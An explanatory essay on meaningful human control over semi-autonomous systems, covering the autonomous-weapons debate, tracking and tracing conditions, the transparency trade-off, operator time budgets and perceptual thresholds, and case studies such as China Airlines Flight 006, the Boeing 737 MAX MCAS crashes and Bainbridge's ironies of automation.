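# Meaningful human control and the transparency trade-off in semi-autonomous systems

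## What meaningful human control and transparency mean

A semi-autonomous system carries out some actions by itself while a person directs or supervises it. Many cars, for example, can steer, keep their distance and brake on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat only watches. The law usually still treats that person as the driver, who must pay attention, take the wheel if the car gets something wrong, and answer for a crash. In 2016 a driver in this position died. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) attributes the death to the car misclassifying a large white truck in front of it as a piece of the sky.

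The driver had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a duty to use them, but it is harder to say whether that amounted to control of the car. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers use the term "meaningful human control" for control sufficient to make a system respond to human reasons and to let others fairly hold a person responsible for what the system does. The operator is the person who uses, supervises or wears the system while it runs. Since operators can hardly control a machine they misunderstand, proposals for meaningful human control often include transparency as well. Transparency has two meanings, which are in tension with each other.

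### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" began in the debate about autonomous weapons, with *Killer Robots* (2013), a report by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works for legal limits on weapons. Article 36 wanted international law to require such control over each individual attack. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute at the US military academy, picks out three elements in the report. The first is that the operator and planners need information about the target area, why the system proposed a particular target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects. The second is that a person must take a positive action to start the attack. The third is accountability for the people who assess the information and carry out the attack.

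Trabucco criticizes all three. She argues that the law of armed conflict already obliges commanders to gather the information, that a compulsory human action removes the speed that made the automation worthwhile, and that accountability matters only after an attack and so has no effect on how the weapon behaves. The last criticism is the weakest. Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 point out in their 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, that people who expect to answer for a system have a reason to build and use it differently beforehand.

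The US Department of Defense had chosen different wording a few months before Article 36 published. Its Directive 3000.09, of November 2012, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, and the 2023 revision keeps the phrase. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible, since the right level may differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that American officials found "control" too restrictive because it suggests a tool that depends on constant human input.

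*Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), which the United States submitted to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, argues that control over a weapon is different from judgment about its use. An operator could control every aspect of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgment, approving each strike it recommends by pressing a button as a reflex. Automation can also carry out human judgment. For example, air-defence systems such as Patriot hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could by hand.

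Part of this disagreement is about what "control" means. Roff and Moyes themselves start from the premise that a person who presses "fire" at a computer's prompt, without clear awareness, does not have human control in any substantive sense. A driver who rests a hand on the wheel to keep an alarm from sounding is in much the same position. The button example therefore counts only against defining control as access to the controls. The substantive disagreement is about when people must exercise judgment. If they can do so in advance, through the design of a weapon and the decision to deploy it, then nobody needs to act at the moment of attack, whereas Article 36 wanted a human action each time.

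### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and military planners use three terms for the operator's position. With a human *in* the loop, the machine waits for a person's decision before it acts, like a car that proposes a lane change and makes it only once the driver confirms. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it, as with the self-steering car. With the human *out of* the loop, the machine acts without further intervention, as a driverless taxi does for most of a journey.

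In a paper for the UN talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) noted that on-the-loop control works only if the operator has enough time and a means to intervene. Even then, the ICRC warned, operators may trust the machine's output over other evidence (automation bias), lose their grasp of the situation, or feel distant from the consequences because a machine is in between (a "moral buffer").

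The labels describe a person's position, which is a poor guide to whether the person controls anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list several ways in which someone in the loop can fall short. They may influence one part of a process but not a more important part. They may lack the information or the options to make a difference. Even if they can make a difference, they may be psychologically unable to respond properly in the circumstances, or they may misunderstand what the machine can do. A driver who has watched a car steer itself well for an hour could easily fail in the last two ways.

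A person who is out of the loop may still have some control. The lawyer Mark Roorda has argued that commanders who follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, can control an autonomous weapon even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the person in control need not be close to the attack in space or time. But they doubt that present procedures are enough, because commanders would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its software's resistance to tampering and its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, on top of their other duties.

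### Tracking and tracing

For a better test, they turn to the philosophy of free will, particularly to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked in 1998 what makes people responsible for their everyday actions. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible for what they do even if genes, brains and circumstances cause their actions. On this view, responsibility requires *guidance control*, which has two conditions.

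The process that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that a person acting through it would, across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, recognise a strong reason to act otherwise and act on it. An agoraphobic who sees every reason to go out and help somebody in the street but still stays indoors does not meet this condition. The process must also be the person's own, which it becomes when they see, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them for those effects. Brainwashing rules out this ownership, but tossing a coin over an important matter does not, because a person who chooses to rely on a coin cannot afterwards blame it.

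Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act, then ask whether the person and machine together meet the tracking and tracing conditions. Because they are compatibilists, they can hold that human responsibility may survive when a decision is handed to a machine. It could not survive if responsibility required a special human power to escape causes.

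Responsiveness to reasons becomes the **tracking condition**: the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. "Respond" has a strict sense here, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A thermometer tracks the temperature because it would have shown something else if the temperature had been different. For the self-steering car this gives a pair of requirements:

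- if a truck were across the road, the car would register an obstacle;
- if no truck were there, the car would register none.

A good record is not enough to show that a system meets the conditions for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake but turned out to be relying on the snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

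The system has to track people's reasons as well as the facts, and the 2016 crash shows that tracking reasons depends on tracking facts. The driver had the strongest possible reason to stop, but the car did not brake because it had classified a truck as sky. The driver was there to catch such errors, so the combination of driver and car failed too. A single crash does not prove that a whole model of car fails the condition. The account allows for a threshold of reliability that depends on the system's purpose, but it does not specify the threshold for cars.

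The reasons also do not have to be the driver's. A car that refuses to speed may frustrate a driver in a hurry and still be under meaningful human control, because it follows rules set by a public authority. Changing the surroundings can also help. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may satisfy the condition on a road that separates cyclists from cars. Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control in this sense, and is to blame because of that control.

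Ownership becomes the **tracing condition**, which requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. The standard example is a drunk driver, who is unfit to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, that person would be responsible instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to chains of many people and machines, and they require the same person to have both kinds of understanding.

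Suppose that the driver of the self-steering car knows the law will blame them for a crash, but believes that the car can recognise a truck in any light. Suppose that its engineers know better, but regard keeping a lookout as the driver's job. The engineers understand the car, the driver accepts the responsibility, and nobody does both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap. Writing the duty into a manual does not close it. They call for training and licensing, and for research into whether drivers are in practice able and motivated to do what the rules expect of them. (Later researchers derived four testable properties from the two conditions.)

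The account is more lenient towards designers than it may look, because tracing requires only one person somewhere in the chain who is "in the position to understand" the system. A car could meet this requirement with an engineer as its responsible person, even if the driver has little idea what the car is doing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a further duty that protects the driver. Before relying on a system, operators must check that it will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must not make that check unduly difficult.

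### Seeing into a machine and seeing through it

Another of their examples illustrates how much depends on what the operator knows. A cockpit gauge always shows ten per cent more fuel than the tank holds. It tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that nobody has told.

The natural remedy is to show the operator more. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart call seeing into a system *reflective transparency*. They use the term broadly, to include seeing a machine's energy use and its effects on its users' abilities. For an operator at work, it means being shown what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next.

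Philosophers of technology and interface designers have long used "transparent" in almost the reverse sense, for a tool that its user does not notice and *sees through* to the task. A skilled carpenter does not notice the hammer while the work goes smoothly, and a blind person who is used to a cane feels the pavement rather than the cane. Wheeler observes in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines* that a device can have either kind of transparency without the other. A technician may understand every part of a device that still takes up all its user's attention, and people may use a device without noticing it or understanding how it works. Andrada and colleagues suggest Facebook's ranking of posts as an example of the second case, because people use it to follow their friends without noticing it and can see or change very little of how it works.

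Their main example is a navigation app. On the road it should be easy to see through, because obtrusive alerts about every change of route would be dangerous. At other times the driver may want to know why the app recommends one route over another, or to change how it chooses. They link this to two levels of agency. People need to see through a tool to act fluently towards a goal, and to see into it to reflect on it and change how they use it. A device probably cannot offer a high degree of both at once. But it can give its reasons while the driver plans the route and show a plain arrow at the junction, so the conflict is milder over a whole journey than at any one moment.

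Seeing through a device has its own danger, which Wheeler explains well. Image classifiers sometimes categorise things differently from people. In one experiment, researchers altered pictures of cars so slightly that nobody could see the change, and the network no longer classified them as cars. If such a classifier is part of a device that its user has stopped noticing, the user will act on its mistakes without knowing it. Wheeler gives the harmless example of a hypothetical shopping trolley that colour-codes food by how healthy it is and gets a few snacks wrong. A car that misclassifies a truck as sky makes the same kind of mistake, and the better it has steered until then, the less reason its driver has had to think about what it detects.

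The transparency trade-off is the claim that information which helps an operator understand a machine also takes up attention or time, or makes the machine less fluent to use. It covers two separate conflicts. The first is between information and attention. Every message uses some of the operator's limited attention, so a designer can ease this conflict by showing less or by showing it at a better time. The second is between a tool that the operator can inspect and one that the operator stops noticing in use. Showing fewer messages does not resolve this conflict, because even a single well-timed message shifts the operator's attention from the task to the tool. The conflict arises even with an artificial hand that has no display, since its wearer may want to know why the grip has tightened but also wants to stop thinking about the hand.

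Two terms from the study of human performance help separate the benefits of transparency from its drawbacks. *Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A driver with situation awareness sees brake lights ahead, realises that traffic has stopped, and foresees that the car will not slow down in time. *Mental workload* is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. A display is worth having if it improves situation awareness more than the added workload reduces it, and the same display can help on an empty road but hinder at a busy junction. Too little work is also a problem. Trabucco's Modern War Institute article notes that supervisors of autonomous weapons may face both events too fast for them to follow and long periods in which nothing holds their attention.

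Wheeler looks for a "sweet spot" between a tool that goes unnoticed and one that intrudes. His model is the road sign, which a driver notices and uses without interrupting the driving, and can still doubt. His evidence is a study of a device clipped to a supermarket trolley, which used lights and a simple face to show how far a product had travelled and how the shopper's choices compared with other people's. Shoppers said that it did not disturb them, though it slowed them down, and they checked more alternatives when the face was neutral or unhappy. The idea is speculative, as Wheeler says, and a driver closing on a truck often has no time for the slower decisions the shoppers made.

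### Is the concept too vague to use?

The most common complaint about meaningful human control is that nobody can tell when a system has it. Human Rights Watch (2018) found that states at the UN talks referred variously to human control, intervention or judgment, and described it as "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks, but that the phrase had since spread without that qualification. One speaker may therefore mean control over a weapon system, another over its critical functions, and a third over each attack, which leaves engineers not knowing what to build to meet the standard.

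Some of the vagueness is intentional. Roff and Moyes say that the word "meaningful" mainly signals a need for further definition, and that the openness gives states room to negotiate. That is reasonable in diplomacy but gives car designers little help. A better response to the vagueness is to treat meaningful human control as a design principle that people have to specify for each use. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) show what that could look like for weapons. They propose "if–then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's task, where it will operate and how it will perform, and the "then" part sets one of five levels of shared control. At the first level, which gives the human the most control, a human selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them. At the third, the program selects the target and a human must approve it.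 At the fourth, the program selects and attacks under a supervisor who can call off the attack. The fifth level leaves still less to the human.

Governments already treat human control differently from one field to another. Firlej and Taeihagh compared American policy on weapons and cars up to 2018. They found that the Department of Defense insisted on human judgment, while the Department of Transportation's guidance no longer assumed that a vehicle needs a human driver. They distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which rests on justified trust in how the machine will perform. A regulator can ask for more of one kind of control where the other is weak.

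Even after the principle has been specified, people can disagree about how to apply it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that two people may accept the tracking condition and still dispute whether a given car meets it, because one wants the car to follow only the written traffic rules and the other expects it to respect unwritten conventions too. The car's designer has to decide which of these to require, how reliably the car must respond, and which person must understand its limits.

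## Finding the actions an operator cannot perceive or stop in time

The designer first lists everything the system does by itself. For a self-steering car, this would include braking for an obstacle, nudging the wheel against a crosswind, and switching to another way of finding the lane when the road markings fade. The designer then checks whether the driver could notice each action in time to change it. If not, the action is *below the perceptual threshold*. It may happen too fast, like emergency braking, or be too small to feel, like a single nudge of the wheel. The car may also give no sign that the driver could recognise, such as when it switches its way of finding the lane without showing a message.

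The designer should record which of these reasons applies, because the remedies differ. Extra time won't help a driver who doesn't know what to look for, nor will a brighter warning light help one who has only a tenth of a second to react. The list should also describe what each action would look like if the sensor behind it failed. A small steering correction against the wind is harmless, but if a faulty sensor makes the car keep correcting for wind that isn't there, the car could leave its lane.

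### Too fast

The *time budget* is the time between the first available sign of a problem and the last moment at which intervention still works. Within it the operator has to detect the sign, understand it, decide what to do and make a movement, and the machine has to carry out the command:

detection + understanding + decision + movement + machine delay ≤ time budget

Missile defence is a clear example because the missile's distance and speed determine how much time is available. Suppose a ship's radar first detects an incoming missile 9 km away, and the last useful point to intercept it is 1.5 km away. The missile covers the 7.5 km in between in 25 seconds at 300 metres per second, but in only 8.3 seconds at 900. Suppose also, for illustration, that the operator needs 3 seconds to notice the alarm, 8 to work out whether the object is a missile or an airliner, 5 to decide and 1 to press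 the button, and that the interceptor needs another 5 to launch and reach its target. These steps take 22 seconds in total, so the operator can stop the slower missile with 3 seconds to spare but is nearly 14 seconds too late for the faster one.

Better training could not make up those 14 seconds, because the interceptor takes 5 seconds, which leaves the operator 3.3 seconds to do everything required. Letting the system launch by itself and giving the operator a veto would not help much, since 3.3 seconds is barely enough to notice the alarm, and a useful veto also requires judging whether the launch is a mistake.

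The designer can use the same calculation to work out what would have to change. With these times, the operator can deal with missiles travelling at up to about 340 metres per second, roughly the speed of sound. To keep the operator in the same role against a missile travelling at 900 metres per second, the radar would have to detect it 21.3 km away.

Several slow targets can leave an operator as short of time as one fast target. Suppose that a second missile, also flying at 300 metres per second, appears 5 seconds after the first, and that the operator handles one at a time, spending 17 seconds on each. The operator finishes with the second missile 34 seconds after the first appeared. The interceptor would reach it at 39 seconds, 9 seconds too late. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) lists responsibility for many systems running in parallel as a separate problem from responsibility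 for very fast or very slow systems. She suggests breaking down a robot swarm's decisions before the operation so that people can understand and oversee them.

Designers can easily overestimate a time budget, because the operator can only start responding when the display shows the problem, which may be after it begins. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) plots trades on American exchanges during half a second of an otherwise typical day, and finds waves of successive trades that reached the market-wide price feed at the same moment, so anyone watching the feed would have seen the earlier trades late. Averages can also mislead. If the budget leaves 3 seconds to spare for an operator who identifies the missile in 8 seconds, one who needs 12 will miss it. The designer should therefore plan for slow operators and base the figures on measurements, like those that researchers have made of drivers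 taking back the wheel.

Stock markets provide plenty of data on events that end before anyone could intervene. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), published in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for sudden jumps. They counted an event when a price moved at least ten times in a row in one direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, or about 14 per trading day. One share lost 14 per cent of its price in 25 milliseconds. For comparison, they cite 650 milliseconds as the time a chess grandmaster takes to realise that her king is in checkmate, and about a second as the least time people need in many activities to notice such a cue and physically react.

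Johnson and colleagues also found that the sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, so each doubling in size made an event rarer by the same factor. The pattern broke down when they included sudden rises shorter than about 950 milliseconds or crashes shorter than about 650. They interpret the break as a transition from a market of people and machines to one in which only machines set prices.

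They explain the jumps by crowding. In their model, *N* traders choose among 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies based on the last *m* price movements. Programs that must act within milliseconds can use only a little history, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, there are 16 strategies, and a market of 1,000 programs would have about 60 using each one, all liable to buy or sell at the same moment. The typical price swing grows roughly with the square root of *N* while strategies outnumber traders, but with *N* itself once traders outnumber strategies.

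The price data do not identify the traders, however, and Johnson and colleagues accept that other explanations may fit. Later researchers have proposed several. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) traced 68 per cent of 5,140 such events from four volatile months to intermarket sweep orders. A trader who sends such an order has to match the best price on every exchange, but only for the quantity on offer at that price. The rest can then be filled at worse and worse prices on a single exchange, even if other exchanges have better ones. Golub and colleagues therefore blame the trading rules and the division of the market among many exchanges.

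*Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) attributes at least 60 per cent of the events to large market orders, which are orders to trade immediately at whatever price is available. It concludes that high-frequency trading was not the primary cause of most events. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) applied the same definition to 100 heavily traded American shares in two later years, and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. It found that the events tended to occur when few traders were offering to buy or sell near the current price. The increase is weak evidence of a trend, because a third of the 2021 events happened on one day in January, during a scramble by traders who had bet on falling prices.

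Studies since 2012 have weakened the claim that competition between algorithms causes these events, but human traders still have too little time to react. The events in Golub and colleagues' sample lasted 413 milliseconds on average, less than half the second that a quick human reaction takes. The cause does affect the remedy, however. If sweep orders start most of the events, a regulator could prevent many of them by changing one rule, without slowing the computers down.

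An operator who can undo an action also has more time to respond than one who can only prevent it. Braun and colleagues found that a quarter of prices had almost recovered after a single trade, but fewer than 40 per cent recovered completely within a hundred trades. Unlike a missile strike, a trade can sometimes be cancelled afterwards, which lets the exchange correct some of the damage.

### Too small

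The *just-noticeable difference* is the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can reliably detect. Experimenters often set it at the change that people notice in half of the trials. According to Weber's law, which takes its name from the nineteenth-century German physiologist Ernst Weber, this difference is a roughly constant fraction of the stimulus that is already there:

Δ*I* / *I* = *k*

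Here *I* is the strength of the stimulus, Δ*I* is the just-noticeable difference and *k* is a constant that depends on the sense and the task. The law holds best for stimuli of moderate strength and fails for very weak ones.

Suppose that *k* is 0.15 for the torque, or turning force, that a driver feels in a steering wheel. A driver holding the wheel with 2 newton-metres on a slightly sloping road would notice a change of 0.3 newton-metres. In a bend that requires 6 newton-metres, the change would have to reach 0.9. If a lane-keeping system added 0.5 newton-metres, the driver would notice it on the slope but not in the bend, where a wrong correction could well be more dangerous.

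Slow changes are especially hard to notice because people mostly compare what they feel now with what they felt a moment ago. If the torque on the sloping road rises by 0.02 newton-metres every second, the driver feels no difference from one second to the next. After a minute the driver is holding an extra 1.2 newton-metres, four times the just-noticeable difference at the start.

A busy operator can also miss changes much larger than laboratory thresholds suggest, because those thresholds come from people who are paying attention and know what to feel for. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles, was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally correct this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot controlled only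 the surfaces on the wings. To keep the right wing from dropping, it turned the control wheel to the left, and had to turn it further as the aircraft slowed. The figures below come from the *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
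| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | near the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | near the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left | 64° right |

The wings stayed almost level until the autopilot reached the limit of its control. The control wheel never turned faster than about 0.4 degrees per second, roughly four times the speed of a clock's minute hand. When the captain switched off the autopilot to lower the nose more quickly, the aircraft rolled further to the right, entered cloud and fell more than 31,000 feet before he could stabilise it. Two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries.

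The cognitive scientist Donald Norman made the flight a standard example in the study of automation. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), published in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in 1990, he argued that the autopilot's fault was that it didn't tell the crew its correction was growing. If the captain had handed the controls to a first officer instead, Norman argued, the first officer would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have looked for the cause.

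Norman supports this with another flight, from a 1987 report. The second officer mentioned that the fuel in one tank was falling although he was feeding the engines from a different tank, and he did not know why. His remark made the captain look around the cockpit, where he saw that the control wheel was off centre. The autopilot had been compensating for the imbalance as fuel leaked from one wing. Norman later took part in an informal re-creation of the leak in a simulator. The second officer in the simulator had read the accident report and still failed to notice the wheel.

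According to the NTSB, the crew of Flight 006 knew that an engine was in trouble, although Norman writes that they were unaware of the developing problem. The flight engineer had told the captain that the engine had failed, and the first officer had pointed out that the aircraft was losing speed. They had overlooked how much of the autopilot's limited control remained. The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. This is compatible with Norman's criticism of the design, because a captain who is busy with a failed engine especially needs somebody to tell him that the autopilot's correction is growing.

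The first officer did report the falling speed and later the bank, but he could not report the effort of holding the wings level, because the autopilot was doing it. Norman's comparison therefore works only for a co-pilot who is flying the aircraft. It also assumes that the crew talk to each other. Norman describes a 1979 crash in which the first officer did not realise that his captain was incapacitated, because the captain rarely answered him anyway. In simulator trials by United Airlines, captains pretended to become incapacitated during the approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

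### Not shown

MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, made movements that pilots could see and feel. The aircraft's large engines sat further forward than on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, it tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. It could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with a switch on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

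On Lion Air Flight 610 on 29 October 2018, that sensor's reading was wrong by about 21 degrees, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing the controls to the first officer. The aircraft then dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 final report that the lack of information about MCAS in the manuals and training had made it harder for the pilots to understand what was happening.

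The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew survived by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. Afterwards the captain reported that the speed trim system, another automatic function that routinely moves the tail, was "running to the wrong direction". The crew had seen the movement, but nobody had told them about the system causing it. They attributed it to one they knew about, and a stronger signal would not have corrected that mistake.

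The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that Boeing had asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2016 to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, though its officials responsible for pilot training did not know that Boeing had made the software much more powerful. Boeing argued that pilots already had a procedure for when the tail moved without their command, and that they could follow it without knowing the cause. This argument relies on the transparency trade-off, since it treats an explanation as information pilots can do without.

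Boeing's safety assessment also assumed that a pilot would recognise and counter an unwanted movement within about four seconds. The House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the movement without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. On Lion Air 610, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. Pilots who did not know that MCAS existed had to use part of the four seconds to work out whether these were separate faults.

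### What each kind of action calls for

If a machine acts too fast for an operator to stop it, it should be slowed down or people should set limits before it acts. Slowing it down helps only if the delay gives the operator enough time to intervene. The American stock exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, which affects competing computers but is too short for a person watching a screen to react.

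A longer delay may defeat the purpose of the system. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief makes this argument about defending computer networks. It cites an industry tracker in which the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack on it fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If a person has to approve every repair, attackers may exploit the flaw first. The piece also argues that reviewers who redo the machine's work give up most of its speed, while those who do not redo it contribute little. That is too sweeping because, as the piece concedes, a reviewer can sometimes catch an obvious error without repeating the whole analysis. But it is a fair criticism of designs that require an operator's approval without allowing time to think about the decision.

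Devitt suggests that commanders could decide in advance how a weapon may act and authorise those actions in an "advance control directive". The idea resembles an advance care directive, which tells doctors what to do if a patient can no longer decide. To prepare the directive, commanders would run the weapon in a slowed-down simulation and work through its decisions one at a time. Devitt does not settle what the law should require of such a directive or whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for one. A simulation can prepare commanders only for situations that someone thought to include. Other situations require limits, as Knight Capital's loss of about $460 million in 45 minutes of faulty automated trading in 2012 suggests.

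An action that is too small for the operator to notice needs an amplified signal. On Flight 006, the useful signal was the share of its available control that the autopilot had already used, which rose from 31 per cent at 10:12:30 to 87 per cent by 10:13:10. A warning at 87 per cent would have come 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 83 seconds before the aircraft was banking 23 degrees to the right. If a change is slow as well as small, a display can speed it up. Devitt proposes speeding up slow systems in simulation so that people can judge their behaviour. Replaying the previous minute in a few seconds would make the drift of the control wheel obvious.

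Norman thought that any competent programmer could write a warning for one known problem of this kind, but that nobody knew how to build a monitor that would detect the next, slightly different problem and report it without becoming a nuisance. He had seen designers give every instrument its own alarm, and he compared some of the results to a back-seat driver. Designers therefore have to choose which signals to amplify, and the list of actions helps them choose. The best candidates are corrections that can hide a growing fault until the machine reaches a limit.

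When a system does not show an action, operators need to be told that the function exists, what triggers it, how it behaves when its sensors fail and how to stop it. Boeing described MCAS to airlines in November 2018, after the Lion Air crash. Four months later, another faulty sensor triggered it on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The pilots switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, as the procedure required, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. They switched the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died. The NTSB maintained that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures, which included controlling the aircraft's speed. But pilots did not have to practise handling an MCAS failure in a simulator before flying the 737 MAX, even after Boeing's disclosure.

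## Checking whether someone who only watches can take over

An operator may have enough time to intervene and still fail to do so. In 2024 the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and keeping distance under the driver's supervision. For 109 crashes, investigators had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. These figures don't measure how often supervising drivers fail, because the sample excludes drivers who braked in time. Besides allowing enough time, the designer needs to know what state the operator will be in after an hour or a year of watching a machine that works.

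### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined this problem in industrial plants and on flight decks. Engineers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable. They automate the parts they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the automated parts and take over when they fail.

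Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. When experienced operators change the output of a plant, they make few adjustments and the output settles quickly, whereas beginners overshoot in both directions. A former expert who has spent months watching may now control the plant like a beginner. If the output starts to swing after a takeover, this operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own lack of practice. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has already gone wrong, so they require more skill than ordinary operation.

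The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who responds to an alarm hasn't had that time and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge concludes from Norman Mackworth's lookout experiments that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators therefore have to rely on an alarm, but it is then unclear who would notice if the alarm failed. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

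Bainbridge's most radical point is that when a computer makes decisions because people would make them worse, an operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task", she writes. That is too strong for a driver, who can see that the car is heading for a truck without knowing how the car chose its path. Supervision is more promising where the operator has evidence that does not come from the machine.

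Later evidence supports Bainbridge more on knowledge than on manual skill. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments.

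Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) give a more recent example from medicine in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*. They cite a 2025 study of doctors in Poland who had begun to use artificial intelligence to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of the fall. Margondai and colleagues distinguish a loss of attention, which a person can restore within a session, from a loss of competence, which takes sustained practice to rebuild. Their model is a theory without new data, but the distinction is useful to designers because an alarm can restore operators' attention within seconds but can't restore a lost skill.

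### Out of the loop

Engineers call the resulting decline *out-of-the-loop performance loss*. People who have been supervising a machine are slower to notice a fault, or worse at dealing with it, than people who have been doing the task themselves. In the 2000 presentation *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Mica Endsley attributes this to lost skill and lost situation awareness. Situation awareness suffers because people stop checking a machine they trust, automation removes some of the feedback they used to get, and they remember and understand less when they watch a decision than when they make it.

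Her example is American Airlines Flight 965, which crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. The crew meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked "R". When they entered that letter, the flight computer selected Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice. They then tried to work out what had happened and turned back, but kept descending, apparently without realising how close they were to the mountains.

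Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the mechanism in 1995 with a navigation task in which people received different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. When the program failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide for themselves. They had perceived the information about as well as the others but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. If that is right, displaying the same information more prominently will be of limited help.

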